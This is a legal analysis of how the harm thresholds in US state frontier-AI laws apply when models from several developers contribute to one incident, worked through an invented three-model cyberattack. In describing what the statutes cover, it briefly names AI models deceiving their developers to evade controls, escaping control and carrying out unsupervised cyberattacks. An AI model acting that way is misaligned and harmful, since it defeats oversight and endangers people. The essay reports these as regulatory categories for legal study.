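# Catastrophes involving several AI models or developers: how legal harm thresholds apply

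## The harm thresholds and the problem of a shared catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. All three laws use a harm threshold to separate catastrophes from lesser harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Large companies that build frontier models must plan for risks of harm above the threshold and publish how they manage them. Any company that builds a frontier model must tell the state when harm on that scale occurs. The threshold does not measure fault or determine what anyone owes the victims.

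The harm threshold is fairly simple to apply when one company's model does all the damage, but much harder when models from several developers contributed to the same event, because legislators wrote the definition around a single developer and did not specify how it applies to more than one.

The wording comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis of a second bill, SB 53. Late amendments narrowed SB 53 too. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits, excluded models below a set level of training compute, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, among other changes. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025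 with different terms, then replaced most of it in March 2026 with text modeled on California's. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, describes the three states' definitions as "virtually identical", and a comparison of the texts supports that description.

### The definition, part by part

In short, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things. The full definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence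 Safety Measures Act* use the same wording with minor changes. Whether a developer has duties can depend on any one part of the definition.

The definition concerns a risk, which a developer has to judge in advance. The laws cover harm that has already happened under a separate term, "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A developer may therefore face the same threshold twice, first when it forecasts harm and again when it counts casualties after an incident.

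The risk has to arise through the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage matters because thieves can copy a model that its developer never released. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, including by selling access to it or publishing it for anyone to download. Giving a model to a third party mainly so that the party can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

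A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Compute is only an indirect measure of capability, so a very capable model trained with less compute falls outside the definition. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer, subject to most of the heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

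The developer's conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm. None of the three laws defines this phrase, and its meaning depends on older case law about causation. On its face, the conduct need not be the only cause. The phrase applies to both the casualties and the property damage, but summaries can obscure this. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, inserts the word "cause" before the dollar figure, where the enacted text does not have it.

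"More than 50" means at least 51 deaths and serious injuries combined, although the California committee's synopsis shortens the test to more than 50 deaths. The property threshold is an alternative to the casualty threshold, and nothing in the text allows the two kinds of harm to be added together, so an incident with 40 casualties and $900 million of damage meets neither. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. If an attack on a company did $300 million of damage to its equipment and reduced its market value by $20 billion, only the $300 million would count. The text leaves open whether a developer must count all the harm in an incident to which its model contributed, or only the part attributable to that model.

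All the harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase the laws do not define either. It plainly prevents a regulator from adding up harm from unrelated events, so ten separate frauds of $200 million each would not meet the threshold, even though the losses total $2 billion. It is less clear how far apart in time or place two linked events can be and still count as one incident.

The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following listed acts:

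1. giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

Human supervision matters only to the second act. Expert help with a nerve agent satisfies the list even if a person directs the model at every step, but helping to hack a power company under a person's close direction does not, at least on its own.

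The definition has three exclusions. The first is for risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and the second is for lawful activity of the federal government. The third is for harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", provided that the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. Another AI model is presumably "other software", so this is the only part of the definition that addresses combinations. The exclusion adds little, because a model that made no material contribution was already outside the definition. It also gives no guidance for a combination in which two models both contributed.

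### What the laws require, and from when

Most of the duties concern planning and disclosure. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it has set another reasonable schedule. Before releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.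 The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report any critical safety incident pertaining to one of its frontier models. Harm above the threshold is one kind of critical safety incident. A developer must also report if unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, leads to the death or bodily injury of even one person. The last kind of incident requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

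| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duty to have a framework | since January 2026 | from January 1, 2027 | from January 1, 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to alert an authority if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
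| Yearly independent audit of large developers | no | no | from January 1, 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they can start before the developer is certain. In California, the 15 days run from discovery.

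The penalties are for breaching these duties. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, misses an incident report or departs from its own framework. Illinois adds failure to have the audit done. Neither list includes causing harm, so if a large developer's model contributed to a hundred deaths, and the developer had followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe no civil penalty under those provisions. The victims would also receive nothing under them, because both laws rule out a private right of action, meaning that an injured person cannot sue on the ground that a developer broke the statute. Both laws leave rights and remedies under other law unchanged. Victims would have to seek compensation under tort law, the general law on civil wrongs, which has its own rules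 for dividing a loss among several parties and does not depend on the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, has nearly the same definition. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance, in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

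The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the two figures and the requirements of a single incident and a material contribution. It changes the list of acts in two ways that could matter when several models are involved. It adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and it replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that helped a person develop a cyber weapon could therefore fall within the list even if the person supervised it throughout. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so it is hard to tell how far this reaches. The bill would also make theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

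The bill has made little visible progress. As of early September, the bill tracker LegiScan listed only its introduction and referral to two House committees (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was still pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on keeping models contained. Eleven AI bills did clear committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

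Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what shape federal AI legislation will take and think the states may move faster. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. For now, the relevant laws are the three state laws.

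### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a licensee's, and users send requests to those servers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, train it further or remove its safeguards. The developer generally cannot see what people do with their copies and has no way to recall them.

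The definition of catastrophic risk is the same for open-weight and closed models, and an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier model. But releasing the weights affects what the developer can know about an incident, and it allows others to change the model before it does any harm.

### One incident, three models

The following case and its figures are invented. After January 1, 2027, when all three state laws are in force, an attacker carries out a cyberattack using three AI models, each made by a different developer. The attack leaves 64 people dead or seriously injured and causes $1.5 billion in property damage.

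| | Access | Training compute | Part in the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | closed | above 10^26 operations | carried out the attack without human supervision |
| Model B | closed | above 10^26 operations | did preparatory work under a human's direction |
| Model C | open-weight, modified by the attacker | below 10^26 operations | did planning work |

The incident as a whole exceeds both thresholds, the 50-person one by 14 people and the monetary one by $500 million. But the duties fall on developers, and each developer has to decide whether the definition fits its own model.

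The law applies most clearly to Model A's developer. Its frontier model carried out a cyberattack without supervision, which is a listed act, and it seems hard to deny that the model contributed materially to the harm. The developer might still argue that it is not responsible for all 64 casualties. That argument could succeed if the law compares only a developer's share of the harm with the threshold. If the harm were split evenly between Models A and B, each would account for 32 casualties and $750 million of damage. Both figures are below the thresholds, so the event would not count as a catastrophe for either developer.

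Model B is a frontier model and may have contributed materially, but a person directed its work, so unlike Model A, it did not itself carry out an unsupervised cyberattack. The definition refers to a developer's "frontier model" and then to an incident "involving a frontier model" that does a listed act, and it does not expressly require the two to be the same model. Whether Model A's act can satisfy the definition for Model B's developer depends on whether "a frontier model" in the second phrase can mean a model other than Model B.

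Model C is not a frontier model. If its developer has trained no frontier models, the developer has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever role Model C played in the planning. The attacker's changes to the model complicate this only if they involved a very large amount of further training.

Nothing in New York's amended act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The developers of Models A and B could therefore both make this argument. The provision does not specify how the threshold or the duty to report would apply if one of them is right.

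## Whether the total harm or each model's share is counted

The number in the definition could refer to the total harm or to each model's share, and this determines whether Model A's developer can avoid the harm threshold by attributing some of the harm to the other two models.

### What the number measures

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines the risk as the possibility that a developer's conduct will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The threshold of more than 50 people applies to the harm that the conduct contributes to, and the definition sets no numerical threshold for the size of the contribution.

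Everyday English has the same distinction. Someone who gives $20 to a campaign that raises $2 million has contributed to a $2 million total but not contributed $2 million. If legislators had wanted to count shares, they could have required the developer's conduct to account for more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of the damage.

The next words in the definition support this. The harm must arise "from a single incident", so the incident determines which casualties and damage to add up. The frontier model appears only as something the incident involves, and nothing in the phrase limits the total to harm from one model.

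The grammar does limit each developer's total to the casualties its model contributed to, which may be only some of those in an incident. Suppose an attack shut down two hospitals, with 40 casualties at the first and 24 at the second, and a model helped only with the attack on the second. Its developer's conduct would have contributed to the death or injury of 24 people, and the other 40 would not count for that developer even though they arose from the same incident. The limit makes no difference in the earlier invented attack, because the planning, preparation and execution all led to the same 64 casualties, so each developer's total is 64.

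### Three ways to count

Under the total-harm reading, all 64 casualties and all $1.5 billion of damage count toward the threshold for every developer whose model contributed materially. The share reading first divides the harm among the models. One version then compares each model's share with the threshold separately, while the other adds up the shares of each developer's models and compares that sum with the threshold.

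Suppose Models A and B each account for about 24 casualties and $0.57 billion of damage, and Model C for about 16 casualties and $0.37 billion. These figures are rounded, and another method of dividing responsibility would give different ones. A share of 24 casualties is a fraction of the responsibility for all 64, expressed as a number of people, and does not refer to 24 particular victims.

| | Total-harm reading | Share reading, per model | Share reading, per developer |
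|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 people, $1.5 billion: above | 24 people, $0.57 billion: below | 24 people, $0.57 billion: below |
| Model B | 64 people, $1.5 billion: above | 24 people, $0.57 billion: below | 24 people, $0.57 billion: below |
| Model C | 64 people, $1.5 billion: above | 16 people, $0.37 billion: below | 16 people, $0.37 billion: below |
| Variation: one company made both A and B | 64 people, $1.5 billion: above | 24 people, $0.57 billion for each model: below | 48 people, $1.13 billion: above, on property alone |

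All three models exceed the threshold on the total-harm reading, and none exceeds it on either version of the share reading. The result has no practical effect for Model C, which is too small to be a frontier model. The two versions of the share reading differ only when one developer has several models in the incident, as in the last row.

The laws do not settle whether shares would be counted per model or per developer. The definition refers to "a frontier model" in the singular, and the risk summaries in a transparency report cover only the model the developer is releasing. But a developer's framework covers all its frontier models, and the developer must report incidents that pertain to "one or more" of them. Courts also usually read the singular in a statute to include the plural. If shares counted at all, adding them up per developer would make more sense, because otherwise a company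 could reduce each model's share by splitting a task among several of its own models. Companies already have ordinary reasons to split tasks this way, such as saving money by having a large model plan and cheaper ones carry out the steps.

### The case for counting the total

Besides the grammar, the main argument for counting the total harm is that the laws contain no rule for dividing it. Legislators did write rules on what counts as damage, such as the one that excludes falls in share value, so the omission does not look like a general oversight about counting. A rule for dividing harm would have fit naturally in the exclusion for harm in combination with other software, but that exclusion applies to either all of the harm or none of it.

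Two of the three legislatures knew how to write a rule on shares, because they wrote one for administrative costs, though not for harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to cover the state's costs of administering the law in "pro rata shares", and the Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar rule.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, had a comparable exclusion for a model combined with "other software, including other models", which shows that its drafters had considered several models acting together. This exclusion too was all or nothing, and depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care that people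 could reliably attribute a model's actions, and the critical harms resulting from them, to that model. SB 53 has no such duty, so a regulator who wanted to calculate each model's share of the harm would often lack the records to do it.

SB 53's drafting history gives weaker support for the total-harm reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft set the casualty figure at more than 100 people and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the figure was 50 and the draft counted harm only from a single incident. The Legislature changed the amount of harm required and which events could be added together, but it kept "materially contribute" and added nothing about dividing the harm within one event. In both months the committee's synopsis described catastrophic risks as those that "would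 result in" deaths or damage above the figures, which fits the total-harm reading, though the synopsis is only a one-line summary.

A more practical argument for the total-harm reading is that a large developer has to assess catastrophic risk before it releases a model, when it cannot know which other models an attacker will use or how much each will contribute. Under the share reading, it would have to predict the contributions of its competitors' models, including some that do not exist yet. Under the total-harm reading, it only has to judge whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that its own model will contribute materially to an incident with more than 50 casualties.

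A developer could estimate how much its model adds to a future risk by using the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for making developers' risk thresholds comparable. The proposal cites the California and New York figures and recommends basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each type of risk, it sets out representative scenarios, then separates the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. It also uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a model's capabilities would change the result.

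But the amount of harm a model adds differs from its share of the total. If the hypothetical attack needed all three models, then each model added all 64 casualties, which makes 192 when added together, while shares must sum to 64. Converting added harm into shares would require a further rule, which the laws do not provide. The problem is smaller after an incident, because investigators can at least find out which models took part. The argument from forecasting therefore supports the total-harm reading more strongly for the planning duties than for the duty to report.

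The last argument is that, on the share reading, the same attack with the same victims can stop being a catastrophe because the attacker used more models. If *n* models contribute equally to an incident with *N* casualties, each model's share is *N*/*n*, which exceeds 50 only if *N* is greater than 50 × *n*. With three models, an incident must cause more than 150 casualties to exceed the threshold for any developer. With ten, it must cause more than 500 casualties or more than $10 billion in damage.

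This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the laws. The findings in SB 53 describe timely incident reports as essential for informing public authorities of ongoing and emerging risks, and an attack that combines several companies' models seems like the kind of event a state would want to hear about. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. A court still could not ignore the text, but here the text and the purpose support the same reading.

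### The case for counting only a share

There are still arguments for the share reading. The definition begins with one developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, and the duties that follow are about that developer's own models. It may also seem odd to put a company in the same legal position whether its model did nearly all the damage or a quarter of it. On this view, a law about a company's conduct should count only the harm that conduct caused.

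The definition addresses the developer's conduct by requiring a material contribution. A developer whose model wrote one routine email for the attacker would presumably not meet that requirement, however large the incident was. Dividing the casualties among the models would test the developer's involvement a second time, using a number that legislators set for another purpose. The definition of "deploy" also includes making a model available for combination with other software, so the conduct the laws cover includes combined uses.

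New York's act lets a large developer assert that someone else may be responsible, and this provision comes closest to supporting the share reading. California and Illinois have no equivalent. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that reporting parties could qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. However, the provision applies to harm "resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident". A developer that relied on it would therefore be arguing about who was responsible for an event that already qualifies, not whether the event qualifies. The RAISE Act as first passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had nearly the same provision, also in the section on violations rather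 than in the definition of the threshold.

Proportionality is a better argument, but it matters less in these laws than in a law on damages, because meeting the threshold requires a developer to plan and report but does not make it pay for 64 casualties. A company that played a small but material part in a disaster may also know things that the company with the largest part does not.

A related argument is that each developer should have the whole allowance, because the threshold represents what society will tolerate from each of them. The combined risk could then exceed what society will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, but it has each developer set its own tolerance. One of its examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone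 to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each ran a 10% risk, independently of one another, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). To keep the overall risk at 10%, each of the five would have to stay near 2%.

The same goes for casualties. If the law divided both the harm and the threshold by three for three developers, an equal split would give the same answer as comparing the total harm with the original threshold. The share reading divides the harm but keeps the threshold at 50 people for each developer, so the law becomes more lenient as more developers take part. A lower threshold for each developer may be justified, but there is little reason to let the threshold for total harm rise with the number of developers.

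Finally, Model A's developer could rely on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell what a law requires before the state penalizes them. Courts sometimes resolve real doubt about a penal statute in favor of the party facing the penalty. California's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally weakens this argument by making it harder for a court to choose the narrower reading just because it is narrower, but it cannot override the constitutional requirement of notice.

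The share reading would give developers less notice than the total-harm reading. On the total-harm reading, a developer needs to know how much harm the incident did and whether its own model contributed materially. The total harm will often be in the news, and the developer has to find out whether its model contributed materially on either reading. On the share reading, it would also need to know what its competitors' models did, what someone did with a private copy of an open-weight model, and which method of dividing the harm the attorney general will accept. In New York and Illinois, it might have 72 hours to work this out. A developer could make an honest mistake about its share much more easily than about the total.

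On balance, the total-harm reading is better, mainly because the grammar supports it and there is no method for calculating shares. The qualification about separable harm still applies, so a developer should count in full the casualties its model contributed to and exclude the rest.

### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have decided whether to count the total harm or each model's share, and no commentator seems to have discussed the question directly. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, considers the key ambiguities in SB 53 to be whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the computing power that went into the original, and how to treat a model trained to imitate a larger one. Both concern which models the law covers, and Curl does not address how to count harm when several covered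 models are involved.

Law firms summarize the definition differently, which could mislead someone trying to work out how harm is counted. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replaces "materially contribute to" with "could cause". That wording would help Model A's developer, who could more easily deny that its model caused all 64 casualties than that it contributed to them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* keeps "materially contribute" for the casualties but puts "result in" before the $1 billion, as if property damage had a separate causal test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) follows the enacted wording. None of the firms argues for a way of counting, so their paraphrases are weak evidence for one.

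Curl wants officials to clear up ambiguities early instead of leaving them to years of litigation. This may be difficult for California's harm threshold, because the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of catastrophic risk. New York's act has a section on rulemaking authority, which may let its new office settle the question. Otherwise, the question will probably reach a court only if an attorney general sues a large developer that counted only its own model's share of the harm and did not report.

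Such a case may be slow to appear. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them. A developer that decided its share of the harm was too small to report would file nothing, and outsiders might never learn how it had counted. The developer might explain in its published framework how it counts harm shared with other models, but the laws do not expressly require it to.

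### Earlier and proposed wordings

Three earlier or competing bills word the threshold differently. SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 3444 define "critical harm" as harm of a certain size "caused or materially enabled by" a model or a developer's handling of it. Because the causation wording describes the harm itself, it is a little easier to argue under these bills that only the harm one model caused should count toward the threshold.

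The word "enabled" weakens that argument. If Model B's preparatory work made the attack possible, it enabled the whole attack, including all 64 casualties. Like the current laws, the bills contained no method for dividing harm. The first RAISE Act had a special rule for whether harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted, but the rule did not determine how much of that harm counted. It required the developer's activities to meet three conditions, including that they were a substantial factor in the harm.

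The bills also set different amounts. SB 1047 used "mass casualties", without a number, and at least $500 million in damage for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for certain crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. At that level, counting each model's share separately would have made less difference, since Models A and B would each have exceeded $500 million with shares of $570 million. The first RAISE Act and SB 3444 set the figures at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion.

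The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has proposed a threshold that addresses counting more explicitly. It appears in the institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislators that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable without proof of fault. The institute published the bill in July 2026 with a summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

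The ARCH Act defines catastrophic harm as harm caused by an AI model that results in any of the following:

- the death of 100 or more people, in a single event or from the cumulative operation of one developer's models over any 12 months;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people, counted in the same way;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number;
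- more than $1 billion in property damage "in the aggregate" over any 12 months.

The provision counts deaths in two ways. For a single event, it does not limit the count to one developer's models, so the natural reading is that all the deaths count, however many companies' models were involved. The 12-month alternative adds up deaths across separate events, but only for models that one developer made or controls. If one company's models caused six unrelated accidents with 20 deaths each within a year, the total of 120 would be catastrophic harm. If two companies' models had caused three accidents each, the total for each company would be 60, which is below the threshold. The current state laws would not count the six deadly accidents together in either case, because the accidents are not a single incident.

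The property provision has the 12-month period but does not expressly require the damage to come from a single developer's models. Read alone, it could cover the combined damage from several companies' models over a year. But the definition opens with "harm caused by an AI model", which suggests that the drafters had one model in mind. The institute's summary states only that the thresholds apply per event or over any 12-month period. A legislature that adopted the bill would do well to clarify whether damage is combined across companies, because this could determine whether a company is liable without fault.

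| | Figures for casualties | Figure for property damage | The invented attack, in total | Model A's share alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | above both | below both |
| SB 1047 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | above on property; casualties unclear | above on property; casualties unclear |
| First RAISE Act and SB 3444 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | above on property only | below both |
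| ARCH Act | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more injured | more than $1 billion in 12 months | above on property only | below both |

The table compares only the amounts, not the other conditions in each text. It also leaves out the ARCH Act's provision on critical infrastructure, which the attack might meet regardless of the amounts. Under the ARCH Act, developers would divide the cost among themselves through contribution claims based on each one's causal share of the harm, but only after the threshold had been met.

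### When crossing the threshold helps the developer

Under current state laws, a developer benefits from staying below the threshold. Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have reversed this. It provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union safety requirements, or by making an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to the developer's models for testing.

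The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in property. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Model A's unsupervised cyberattack would probably fit the second description.

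Suppose SB 3444 had been law at the time of the attack, and Model A's developer had met its conditions but had been negligent. If the court counts the total harm, the $1.5 billion of property damage is critical harm, and the developer is not liable for it. If the court counts only Model A's share, $0.57 billion, there is no critical harm, and the property owners can sue under ordinary tort law. The developer would therefore argue for counting the total, and the victims for counting the share. Under SB 315, the law Illinois actually passed, the same developer would argue for counting the share to avoid having to report.

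The 64 deaths and injuries fall below the threshold of 100 on any reading, so they are not critical harm by themselves. Taken literally, the bill would have shielded the developer from claims for damaged property but not from claims by injured people or the families of the dead. The developer might reply that the whole incident qualifies once the property damage passes $1 billion, but the definition does not refer to incidents.

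Under the bill, a negligent developer could also have been liable for all of the harm if its model did $990 million of damage, but for none of it if the model did $1 billion. Courts tend to read statutes narrowly when they take away common-law claims, so an Illinois court might well have preferred the share reading for this bill even if it used the total-harm reading for SB 315. The two laws use different words and serve different purposes, so counting differently under each would not be inconsistent.

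Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, where fault typically does not matter, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

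The experts Munis interviewed did not expect the bill to pass, and it has not. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows that Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, 2026, and that it went to a subcommittee on AI and social media two weeks later. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote. In July, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that month, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it before then.

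## When the acts the law lists are divided among several models

Even if all 64 casualties count for every developer, Model B's developer may have no duties arising from the attack, because Model B itself did none of the acts the law lists. Model B's developer falls under the definition only if Model A's unsupervised cyberattack also counts for that developer.

### Whether "a frontier model" means the same model both times

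The definition uses the phrase "a frontier model" twice, once for the contribution to the harm and once for the listed act. On a narrow reading, both uses mean the same model, so a developer is covered only if its own model does a listed act. On a broad reading, any company's frontier model can do the listed act, as long as the developer's own model contributed materially to the harm.

The grammar favors the broad reading. English usually introduces a thing with "a" and refers back to it with "the" or "that". If an insurer wrote that a garage's repair of a car had contributed to a collision involving a car running a red light, a reader couldn't tell whether it was the repaired car that ran the light. The California Legislature did refer back with "the" elsewhere in the definition. The exclusion for combinations with other software covers harm caused by "a frontier model" if "the frontier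 model" did not materially contribute. The New York and Illinois acts have the same pattern. The act of evading control also refers to a model evading "its" developer or user. If that model always belonged to the developer assessing the risk, "the frontier developer" would have been more natural.

The rest of the statute gives the narrow reading some support. A large developer's framework covers its own models and must explain how the company assesses whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The listed acts seem to describe such capabilities. They may come from the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" that California's late amendments merged into the definition of catastrophic risk. A company can test its own model for these capabilities but usually has much less access to a competitor's.

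The narrow reading also gives developers clearer notice. Model B's developer might have records of what the attacker asked Model B to do but not know whether anyone supervised Model A. But the reporting deadlines depend on what a developer has discovered or has reason to believe, so Model B's developer would not miss a deadline just because it didn't know about Model A's part.

The broad reading fits the purpose of incident reporting better. Under the narrow reading, a company whose model wrote the malicious code for a catastrophic attack might not have to report it because a competitor's model ran the code. The competitor would have to report the attack, but it could not describe how the code was written because it never saw that work.

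The broad reading is somewhat better, though the choice is closer than the one between total harm and shares. The main textual evidence for it is an indefinite article, and drafters do not always choose articles carefully. A court might accept the broad reading and still hesitate to penalize a developer that had relied on the narrow one in good faith.

### One model attacks and another supports it

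In the hypothetical attack, the narrow reading covers only Model A's developer. The broad reading also covers Model B's developer if the preparatory work was a material contribution. Neither reading covers Model C's developer, because Model C is too small to be a frontier model.

Model B's developer would have a weaker case if nobody had supervised the preparatory work. None of the three laws defines "cyberattack", and a state could argue that probing a network or writing code for an intrusion is part of one. On that argument, Model B would have done a listed act itself, so its developer would fall within the definition even on the narrow reading.

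Weapons are different because assistance is itself the listed act. If Model B gave expert help with a nerve agent and Model A released the nerve agent without supervision, both developers would fall within the definition on either reading. The choice of reading therefore matters most when a model supports a cyberattack or another serious crime.

### Several models each supply a part

Models can sometimes achieve more together than any one of them could alone. Suppose the attacker had wanted a chemical weapon and had obtained help from Models A and B that was expert-level only when combined. Neither the narrow reading nor the broad one would cover either developer, because even the broad reading requires a frontier model that provides expert-level assistance, and neither model did so by itself.

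A state would have to argue that the models' assistance counts jointly. It could rely on the usual rule that the singular in a statute includes the plural, so that the definition also covers "frontier models" providing expert-level assistance. A plural subject can describe a joint result, as in "three movers carried the piano upstairs." But the plural could also mean several models that each give expert-level help. A court would probably be reluctant to find a listed act when no single model performed one, especially if neither developer could see what the other's model contributed.

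This gap is smaller than it first appears, because "expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance, not how much of the project it covers, and the law refers to assistance "in" creating or releasing a weapon. A chemist who solves one difficult problem gives expert help even if other people do everything else. The gap remains when each part of the assistance is routine and only the combination is expert-level.

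The exclusion for publicly accessible information creates a similar difficulty. It applies to information that "a frontier model outputs", so each developer could argue that its model's part was available elsewhere, even if the assembled plan was not. The federal FRONTIER Act would not solve this. It would replace "expert-level" with "not publicly available", so it would cover a model that supplied one non-public part, however simple, but perhaps not several models that each supplied public parts.

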